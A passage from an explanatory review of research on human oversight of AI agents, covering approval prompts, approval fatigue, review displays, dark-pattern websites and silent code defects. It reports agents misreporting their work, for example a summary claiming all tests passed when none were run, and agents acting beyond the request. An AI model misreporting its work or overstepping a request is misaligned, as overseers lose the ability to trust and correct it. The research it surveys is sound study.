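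Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI. 新智元 reports that graders who did not know which analyses had involved AI found serious method or coding errors in 6 of the 11 analyses done without it (55%) and 3 of the 50 done with Claude Code (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

If both groups had been equally prone to error, chance would put six or more of the nine flawed analyses in the smaller group less than once in a thousand times. But according to 新智元, the 11 chose to work without AI, so use of the agent was not randomly assigned. People who decline to use a coding agent may be less practised programmers or work differently in other ways, which could explain the gap in errors. The choices and results of 11 people are weak evidence for the article's conclusion that analysts can no longer go back to working without AI.

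If the agent did prevent errors, that would be consistent with the main result, because an agent can write cleaner code than the analyst and still make choices that the analyst should have made. In that case, taking the agent away to protect the analyst's independence could do more harm than good.

### An agent told to take sides

The trial's clearest limit is that the researchers told the agent to take a side and argue for it. An agent without such instructions might push less, but it would not be neutral. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. No analysts in the trial worked with this ordinary version, so the trial does not show how strongly an agent's default preferences sway people.

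The coin flips gave different analysts different leans, which roughly cancelled out across the group. Ordinary use could be worse in this respect, because a model's default preferences would all point the same way. If ten teams use the same model and reach the same conclusion, their readers may count ten independent confirmations when the same set of preferences lies behind all ten. The researchers warn about this kind of false consensus, particularly in AI safety research, where people may use an AI agent to help judge whether AI systems are safe.

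The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data, so it is hard to know how far the 72 points would apply to other work. The analysts knew the methods but not the field, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. Someone who had advised farms for a decade might well have started with firm views on how to measure yield.

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. Researchers register a plan before collecting data so that they cannot pick whichever analysis looks best after seeing the results, and registering late weakens that protection. The delay is unlikely to matter for a 72-point effect whose interval starts at 60, but it is another reason to be cautious about the borderline results on the recommendation.

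Anthropic was also studying its own product. It benefits from the finding that people who used Claude Code made fewer serious errors, and that comparison is the weakest part of the study. The main result is less favorable to the company, since it suggests that human review of the agent's work is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

### Remedies that nobody has tested yet

KIberblick points out that reviewers who look only for errors will not catch this kind of influence, because neither option is an error. Most of the proposed remedies therefore apply during the work. The researchers suggest marking decision points as they come up and having analysts state their own assumptions. An agent could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. Organizations could decide which choices need a person's independent judgement and set aside time for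 it.

KIberblick adds that analysts should note which way they lean before writing a prompt, and record which alternatives the agent proposed and which they checked themselves. Turner would use AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read before they start work, to tell the agent to make each choice explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

The trial tested none of these. Its limited evidence on asking for the analyst's view first is not very encouraging, because analysts who had already stated a preference still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Asking first might work better if the agent then argued both sides.

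Another option is to tell the agent what the analysis is for. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents a medical data set and a prompt stating exactly which effect to estimate. The results suggest that such clear instructions may make an agent's analysis depend less on how someone frames the task. The experiment involved no human participants, and this approach only helps users who already know what they want. At Greenfields, the board could have specified whether productivity meant yield per hectare or yield per dollar, which would have made the agent's opinion on it unnecessary.

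Researchers could test the other remedies in the same kind of experiment by randomly giving some analysts an agent that asks for their view first or presents both sides before stating its assigned preference. They could then check whether the effect falls below 72 points.

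## Letting users edit an agent's plan and approve its steps

In the Greenfields trial, analysts learned the agent's view of each decision only when the analysis reached it. An agent can instead show its whole plan before it starts, let the user edit it, and then ask for approval before each action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of control with 248 people recruited online. They used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model far weaker than those of 2026.

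### Four ways to divide control

He and colleagues assigned each participant to one of four groups of 60 to 64 people. The first group accepted the agent's plans and actions without changes. The second approved or corrected the actions, the third edited the plans, and the fourth did both.

People who edited the plan could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. The agent then turned each main step into a single action, such as booking a particular flight. People who supervised the actions could let each one proceed, tell the agent what to change, or choose a different action themselves. Nobody could change the plan once the agent started carrying it out.

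The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered the whole request in full detail. They measured execution accuracy as the share of tasks with a correct final result, ignoring harmless extras such as a second flight search. At each stage, participants said whether they trusted the agent to get the task right. At the end they filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire.

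Three of the six tasks began with a flawed plan and three with a perfect one. People in a pilot study had judged the three tasks with flawed plans to be riskier than the others, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of a risky task.

### A currency order that lost its second half

In the currency task, the user asks the agent to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan has two main steps. The first is to log in, and the second, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", lists both trades underneath with the right currencies and amounts. The agent can perform only one action per main step, so it logs in, buys the euros and finishes without making the sale, even though the plan looks complete.

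A user could fix this by splitting the second step in two before the agent started. Only 10% and 13% of participants in the two groups that could edit ended up with both trades, and nobody did in the groups that could not edit. Approving each action did not help, because users could judge only the actions the agent proposed. The purchase of euros was correct, and they had no way to add the missing sale.

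For the Japan trip, by contrast, the plan was perfect, but the agent then tended to pick a route that did not match the request. Among people using the agent's own plan, supervising its actions raised the success rate from 6% to only 23%.

### When involvement helped and when it did harm

The table gives execution accuracy for each task.

| Task | Agent's plan (1 to 5) | No involvement | Supervised actions | Edited plan | Did both |
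|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing was most clearly harmful on the alarm task, where the agent's plan was already correct. Plan scores fell on all three tasks that began with a perfect plan, though this comparison is slightly unfair to the participants because a perfect plan can't be improved. Editing did not reliably improve the flawed plans either. It improved the currency plan, worsened the repair plan, and had no clear effect on the credit card plan.

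Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. People may take an editing screen as a sign that something needs changing. The harm may be slightly understated, because He and colleagues excluded four participants who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

The researchers conclude that supervising the agent's actions helps more consistently than editing its plan, but the evidence for this is thin. When the agent followed its own plan, people who supervised its actions did no better on average than people who did nothing (53% versus 54%), and the only clear gain was on the Japan trip.

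Editing the plan also made the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating, and supervising took more effort. Both made people less confident in the stage they had worked on. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since the agent got only about half of the tasks right.

### Trust in plans that looked right

He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. This is stricter than Lee and See's definition because it requires the right judgement on each plan. Participants' trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in all four groups. Half of the plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would also have scored 50%.

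In the published figures, people in the two groups that could not edit trusted both the perfect and the flawed plans 87% of the time on average. He and colleagues attribute this to the plans' plausibility. Every plan had neat numbered steps and covered most of the request, and one participant said there was no room for improvement.

The measure is defective, however, because the researchers asked participants whether carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome, but scored their answers against the quality of the plan. In the group with no involvement, 79% trusted the flawed credit card plan. The researchers counted all of that trust as misplaced, even though the agent got the task right 78% of the time. For the Japan trip, 81% trusted a perfect plan and were counted as well calibrated, although that plan led to the right result only 6% of the time.

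So the experiment is good evidence that people could not tell flawed plans from perfect ones, but weaker evidence about how badly they misjudged any one outcome. They were still too optimistic overall. The group with no involvement trusted 87% of the plans, but only 54% of the tasks came out right.

### Which findings depend on the weak model

Even with a perfect plan, GPT-3.5-turbo reached a wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, nearly always because it filled in a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action. Better models make fewer such errors. The second currency trade was lost because of a rule in this particular system, which would not limit an agent that can take several actions per step. The success rates in the table are therefore weak evidence about current agents.

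The findings about people are more likely to last. Participants trusted sound and flawed plans equally, and their edits damaged plans that needed no changes. With a stronger agent, more plans would already be good, so careless editing would be more likely to do harm. But the remaining flaws might matter more and be harder to spot. Higher stakes could also change how people behave. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and someone moving their own savings might read more closely.

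### Approval in everyday use

Outside the laboratory, people become more likely to give up step-by-step approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions of Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

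More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions' experience. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but the study is observational and other explanations also fit. People who keep using a coding agent for 750 sessions may have been more willing to hand over control from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Everyone began with manual approval, so use of the automatic setting could have grown as people discovered it, even if their trust didn't change. And people who approve each action can object when the prompt appears, so they have less need to interrupt.

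Users sometimes interrupted the agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In about 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data do not show how many errors users let through.

### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans.

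The contrast suggests that people think harder about plans than about single actions. But most approval prompts probably concern harmless commands, which a careful user would also approve, and people can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep the work going, so it is poor evidence of growing trust.

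In one experiment, a research vendor working for Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. They may have been careless from the beginning because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose.

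Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these figures. It was replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 it began making that check the default on individual and team plans.

Cutting the number of prompts does not guarantee that people will look harder at the rest. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the request, such as reading bank transactions. One group approved or refused every action. Another set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. (A third group had an automated reviewer.)

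The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions (95% interval 8 to 32). These participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. The two groups felt equally in control.

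The group with fewer prompts was less careful, which suggests that the number of prompts was not all that mattered. People who had set a rule may have felt that they had already done their checking, but Yan's experiment cannot show this. Yan also added some participants to the rules group later, without randomization. In the original randomized sample the gap was 25 points, though only 16 people in it had used rules. Some of the excessive actions may also have been welcome. In the group that decided on everything, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

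More informative approval prompts may help users reject unsafe actions. In a small exploratory study reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers approved fewer unsafe actions when the prompt repeated the user's original restrictions and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, but they took about twice as long over each decision as with an ordinary prompt.

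### Where early attention pays

Checking early saves the most work because later steps build on earlier ones. Suppose an agent edits an image in 12 steps, taking 10 seconds over each and getting each right 91% of the time. It completes the task without a mistake only 32% of the time (0.91 to the power of 12). If it makes a mistake at step 2 and the user notices at the end, the agent must redo 11 steps, taking 110 seconds. If the user catches the mistake by checking after step 4, the agent must redo only three steps, taking 30 seconds. But every check takes the user time, even when there is no mistake to find.

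*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses this trade-off to decide where an agent should pause. Working backwards from the last step, its method chooses the next check from each point to minimize the expected total time spent checking, finding the error and redoing the work. In a within-subject experiment, 48 people used a simulated agent that paused at these points and one that asked for confirmation only at the end.

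The pauses cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The pauses saved about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

The agent made a mistake in every trial that Zhou and colleagues compared, so these savings apply only to tasks in which something goes wrong. When the agent makes no mistakes, pauses only add time. If the agent in the example got each step right 99% of the time, it would finish without a mistake 89% of the time, and frequent checks would be much harder to justify. The experiment also had no condition in which people approved every step, so it does not show how much time the chosen pauses save compared with that.

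How users are involved early on matters, as well as when. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 486 people to different ways of developing an idea for a new use of car parts, such as sensors or cameras. In the model-led version, participants wrote up to ten words, which GPT-4.1 turned into a full idea that they could revise. In one human-led version, participants developed the idea using analogies and questions from the model. A control group worked without AI.

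| Average score | Model-led | Human-led, with questions | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea quality, rated by industry experts | 3.11 | 2.96 | 2.68 |
| Feeling that the idea was one's own (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 5.71 | 6.11 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 41 | 60 | 57 |

Both versions produced better ideas than working alone, but the model-led ideas were less varied than those developed through questions. In a sample of 20 model-led conversations, 90% of participants accepted the rewrite without developing it further, whereas the questions kept people about as busy as working alone did. The ten-word limit may have caused part of the difference, since it left people in the model-led group little room to contribute. But when a second experiment gave all 640 participants the same limit, the questions again produced more varied ideas and a stronger sense of ownership than the single rewrite.

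Extra effort was not enough by itself to improve people's ideas. In another human-led version, the model offered suggestions instead of questions. Participants found it almost as demanding as the version with questions (58 out of 100), but their ideas were not clearly better in either experiment than those of people without AI.

Maier and colleagues studied a chatbot and a creative task, so their participants had no faulty actions to catch. But an agent could ask similar questions before it drafts a plan, such as which of two trades matters more or which day of a trip is fixed. Researchers could test whether answering them helps people notice when a plan leaves something out.

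## Displays that help people check what an agent did

Approving each step keeps a person at the screen while the agent works. Many people would rather start the agent, do something else and check the result later. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 developers, distinguishes watching an agent as it works (real-time monitoring) from checking its finished output (post-hoc review). In both cases, the problems people can catch depend on what the interface shows them.

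*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review an agent's work after it finishes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. They reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a web browser, run code and save files. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft Research, and they had helped to build Magentic-UI.

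### Small errors in long activity logs

Magentic-UI keeps an activity log with its plan, a description of every action and a summary of each group of actions. It shows a live view of the browser next to the log, along with screenshots that users can open from the log.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, to save a list of all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Although participants could step in at any point, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium answers were wrong.

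The errors were easy to overlook. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

Nine of the 12 people found the log, screenshots or plans too wordy or repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or investigated only if something in it seemed odd. Checking this way can catch an absurd answer, but it can miss a ticket price that the agent estimated, because the estimate looks like any other price.

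The right answer could also depend on what the user wanted. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and Washington State residents had separate prices. The agent assumed that the family did not live in the state. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers designed three displays to make the log easier to check:

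- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification display listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, ticking those the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made, such as that the family would bring no guests.

Participants saw finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. Each display came with three tasks, two of which had wrong answers. The full log was always available alongside the display.

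| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The specification display did best but took the longest. Each display was tested on different tasks, so the specification display could have done best because its errors were easier to spot. The percentages for wrong answers are based on only 23 judgements per display.

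Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a process easy to follow, but an agent can visit the right pages in a sensible order and still copy the wrong number.

Participants liked the original log least overall. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how much they thought each would help them check put the log first because of its detail.

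### More confidence, but no more errors caught

The third study tested 12 new people on a display that combined the full log with the list of requirements and assumptions below it. Clicking an item took the user to the relevant line and screenshot, with the evidence highlighted. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

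Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the original, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of displays and tasks across participants. Participants had about five minutes per task and could browse the web freely.

The counts in this table follow from the published percentages and averages.

| | Original display | New display |
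|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new display did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People caught the same number of errors with each display. The four-point difference in accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that people rejected when using the original display.

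People caught errors about 15% faster with the new display, but the interval for that effect includes zero (g = -0.65, interval -1.54 to 0.12). They were also more confident when they accepted wrong answers, though the evidence for this is only slightly stronger (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if several judgements by the same person were independent.

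If the rise in confidence is real, it could do harm even though accuracy did not fall. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, and that doubt could have led them to look again or ask a colleague before buying the passes. With the new display, people were about equally confident either way, so low confidence was no longer a useful sign that an answer needed rechecking. Faster checking could add to the problem if it encourages people to give the agent more work. The study did not test what people would do with their answers, so these consequences are predictions.

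The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. One participant said the ticks made the system seem completely certain. Software that produced the checklist automatically could add further errors.

Letting participants use a browser freely may also have hidden a difference between the displays, because many did the task themselves. People are unlikely to do that at work, where they usually use an agent to avoid doing the task.

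### Finding evidence and judging the answer

In a study with 14 people, *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a display that picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer. The display opens them as working pages with the agent's search terms and filters still in place, so a user who sees that the agent searched the wrong town can correct the search there. The comparison display gave the answer and ordinary links, and both displays included the full log.

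On tasks they got right, participants took an average of 130 seconds with the working pages and 168 with the links, a statistically significant difference (p < .001). They also found the work easier with the working pages. But when the agent was wrong, they reached the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the working pages and 17 of 28 with the links, so the study does not establish that the pages helped people correct errors.

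The pages probably saved time because so much of a log is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the steps in 96 agent logs mattered for checking the answer. Their software found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence. But a selection from the log can't include pages that the agent should have visited but didn't. In the Magentic-UI study, every participant complained that the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task.

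It is easier to help people look things up in an agent's log than to help them judge whether its conclusions are right. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a visual display of an agent's activity and asked what the agent had done, how long it had spent on each part and what files it had produced. They answered 38% faster than with an older display, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The record contained every answer, but people may need information that it lacks to judge whether an agent's conclusion is right.

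An agent's own summary is a poor substitute for the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared summaries with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the summaries referred to about one action in 11. Any useful summary leaves most actions out, but some also made claims that the log did not support. In one, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had never run them. When an agent departed from its plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than its actual work, so a user who compared only the plan and the summary could wrongly conclude that the agent had followed the plan.

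### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people watching an agent work. Dark patterns are website designs that manipulate users, such as a data-sharing box that is already ticked. The researchers built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with a different dark pattern, and first ran six agents on them without supervision.

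Four of the agents were general-purpose language models connected to a browser, and all four left the data-sharing box ticked. In another task, the site slipped a duplicate item into the cart. One model, Claude 3.7, mentioned the duplicate in its recorded reasoning but went on to the checkout anyway. Agents avoided many other dark patterns without showing any sign that they had recognized them, for instance by picking the first item with a reasonable price.

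OpenAI's Operator, built specifically to use websites, did best. It avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Tang and colleagues then had 22 people do eight of the tasks alone and supervise Operator on the other eight. Participants watched recordings of the agent to keep sessions short and consistent. They could pause a recording, approve the agent's actions by letting the recording continue, or skip the task if they disagreed.

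These averages give each dark pattern equal weight.

| Dark patterns | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator had avoided by itself | 90% avoided | 98% avoided |
| The five where Operator had stopped to ask | 33% avoided | 54% avoided |
| All 16 | 72% avoided | 85% avoided |

The paper's text reports that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results show that supervisors did better than people working alone in ten tasks, no differently in four and worse in two. Each task's figure is based on about 11 people, so one person can shift it by about nine percentage points.

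Tang and colleagues conclude that human oversight improved avoidance, but they compared supervisors with people working alone. The supervisors had the advantage of an agent that could avoid most of the patterns by itself. To measure what the supervisor adds, researchers would need to compare a supervised agent with the same agent unsupervised. On the five patterns where Operator stopped to ask the human to decide, supervisors still went along with the manipulation nearly half the time.

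They did do better on those five than people working alone, partly because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending a task avoids the manipulation but leaves the work undone, so a higher avoidance rate may partly reflect fewer finished tasks.

Two other experiments also found that people working alone fall for about a third of dark patterns, but their results for agents differed. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), 200 people fell for the patterns in 31% to 33% of tasks, and agents did in more than 70%. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided 67.5% of the patterns, and the best agent avoided 68.3%. Whether people avoid dark patterns better than an agent therefore depends on the agent and the websites.

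### A split screen that leaves out the reasons

Participants supervised Operator on a split screen, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions on the website in the other. Eight of the 22 said they kept switching between the panels and often missed actions because the page changed too quickly.

Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent did what it did. If the agent clicks on one brand of bin bags, for example, a supervisor can see the click but not whether the agent chose that brand for its price, its size or its place at the top of the page. One participant assumed that the agent had picked the cheapest product and asked the researcher if that was correct. Supervisors who are working out the agent's intentions have less attention for what the website is doing.

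Supervisors also tended to look only at whatever the agent had selected, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and realized they might be too small. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, and supervisors may have had less to notice when the agent skipped a manipulative offer.

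Many participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms or search through settings, but they wanted to make purchases and choose between reasonable options themselves. They disliked it when the agent chose without asking. The recordings may have added to their feeling of losing control, because they could stop the agent but not redirect it.

The evidence on mental load comes from interviews, which show that people struggled with the split screen. The study did not compare it with another supervision display, so it is unclear whether a different layout would have been easier.

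Showing the agent's reasons on screen might not solve the problem. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skip agents' displayed reasoning because there is too much of it. Reasons can also persuade people when they should be checking, as in the Greenfields trial, where analysts later repeated the agent's arguments as their own. A short reason that the user can verify, such as "cheapest of the six on this page", might avoid both problems. Tang and colleagues suggest placing reasons on the web page, next to the relevant item, but have not tested this.

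### Which features have evidence behind them

Direct links from an answer to its evidence have the strongest support, but only for saving time and effort. Participants used the working pages in every *HANSEL* trial, and the pages were enough on their own for half of the successful checks. No study here shows that these links help people catch more errors.

Lists of requirements and assumptions are popular and did well in the second Magentic-UI study, but people caught no more errors with them in the third. The two lists may have opposite effects, since a ticked requirement suggests that the user can stop checking, while an assumption gives the user something to question. The third study tested both lists together with the links and highlights, so its results don't show which feature raised confidence. Researchers could test a display that lists only assumptions and unmet requirements.

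Participants also wanted summaries that they could expand to see the agent's individual steps, but no study compared such a display with an otherwise identical one without that feature. Users have asked for explanations of why an agent acted, but no study has tested them.

A display may also help more by preventing errors than by revealing them. In a follow-up study with 48 participants, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, the dark patterns team (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent. When people supervised through a plan, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping the ones they saw. Participants' accounts suggest that they stepped in when they could tell that their judgement was needed.

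### Measuring a display by the errors it lets through

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes how thoroughly people think they have checked (perceived oversight), what they do to check (behavioural oversight) and whether they find and fix the defect (effective oversight). Researchers need all three to evaluate a display, but they should judge how good it is by effective oversight. As with other measures of reliance, they should separately count the wrong answers people catch and the right answers they accept. They should also compare people's confidence in their correct and mistaken judgements. A good display would widen the gap in confidence, whereas the new Magentic-UI display appeared to close it.

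The test should also include about as many errors as people meet in practice. Half of the answers in the Magentic-UI study were wrong. If an agent instead got 90 of 100 answers right, and people checked at the speeds and caught errors at the rates found in that study, checking all 100 would take just under six hours with either display and would catch five or six of the ten errors. The new display's advantage would disappear because it saved time only on wrong answers. Each error caught would take more than an hour of checking, which may be worthwhile for bank transfers but probably not for recipes. The time per error caught could be even longer, because people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

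All of these measures require someone to decide first what counts as an error. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) points out that, when a judgement depends on values, people have to choose that standard because they cannot discover it. The aquarium question had no single answer until someone specified the day of the visit and where the family lived. Researchers could specify both in advance and count wrong totals, or leave both open and count the users who notice the agent's assumptions.

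## Programmers and data scientists faced with plausible but wrong work

In programming, researchers can decide in advance what counts as an error. *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) reports an experiment with silent defects, which are errors in an agent's code that its tests do not catch.

The researchers began by asking 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly. Some had done so deliberately, because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. Others realized they had done so only when something visibly went wrong. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

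### Code that passes its checks

Thirty-six participants then wrote six short Python functions with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one function, silently flawed for another and visibly broken for the third, in an order that varied between participants. Participants had to pass a set of automatic checks before moving on. The silently flawed code passed these checks, while the visibly broken code failed and a comment explained what was wrong. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

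In one task, the agent had to add up each gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the flawed version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average is a poor guide to how often programmers miss silent errors in general. These results can't be fairly compared with those for the broken code, because participants had to get the checks to pass to finish the broken-code tasks.

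| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Few participants skipped checking altogether. More than half of the misses came from general checks, which also included asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. These participants rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 misses, possibly because they had done some checking and seen nothing wrong.

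### What typing, gaze and heart rate revealed

Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing, and software logged their typing, cursor movements and tests. If any of these signals had shown when someone had stopped checking properly, an agent could have used it to prompt them.

Most of the signals were of little use. Participants typed and moved the cursor about as much with silently flawed code as with correct code, after the researchers adjusted for time on task. Heart rate and breathing did not reliably differ between the three kinds of output, or between defects people fixed and those they missed.

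On average, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect (147) than in tasks where they missed it (167). But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other showed the opposite pattern, with slightly more points per minute in the task they got right. The overall difference therefore probably reflected who fixed the defects, or which tasks they had, more than how closely they were looking.

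Time was a better guide to whether participants caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But someone who finds a defect then has to repair the code and test it again, so some of the extra time was a result of catching the error, and making people review for longer would not necessarily make them catch more.

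People's ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative. The 16 people who fixed the defect in one task but missed the one in the other rated themselves almost a full point higher, out of five, on the task where they caught it. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, since those who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than the rest.

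### How long a warning lasts

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after visibly broken code, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that a single success is enough to undo the effect.

The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The paper's totals also imply 14 fixes after a visible failure, one more than these two figures add up to. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after seeing broken code (39% and 40%).

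Feedback may have had more effect. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognized the defect more often. One participant suspected a trap after learning that a solution had failed. But everyone received both feedback and practice, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Confidence in solutions to the silently flawed tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of five.

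### What programming experience changed

Participants who called themselves beginners fixed 2 of 12 silent defects, those in the middle about 39%, and advanced programmers 8 of 14. The correlation between programming skill and fixing defects was moderate (0.34, p = 0.041), and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so knowing how to program seems to have mattered more than being used to delegating.

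Even the advanced programmers missed 6 of 14. They worked on short functions with the requirements in front of them, which is easier than reviewing a change to a large code base.

### A prediction model that had already seen the answers

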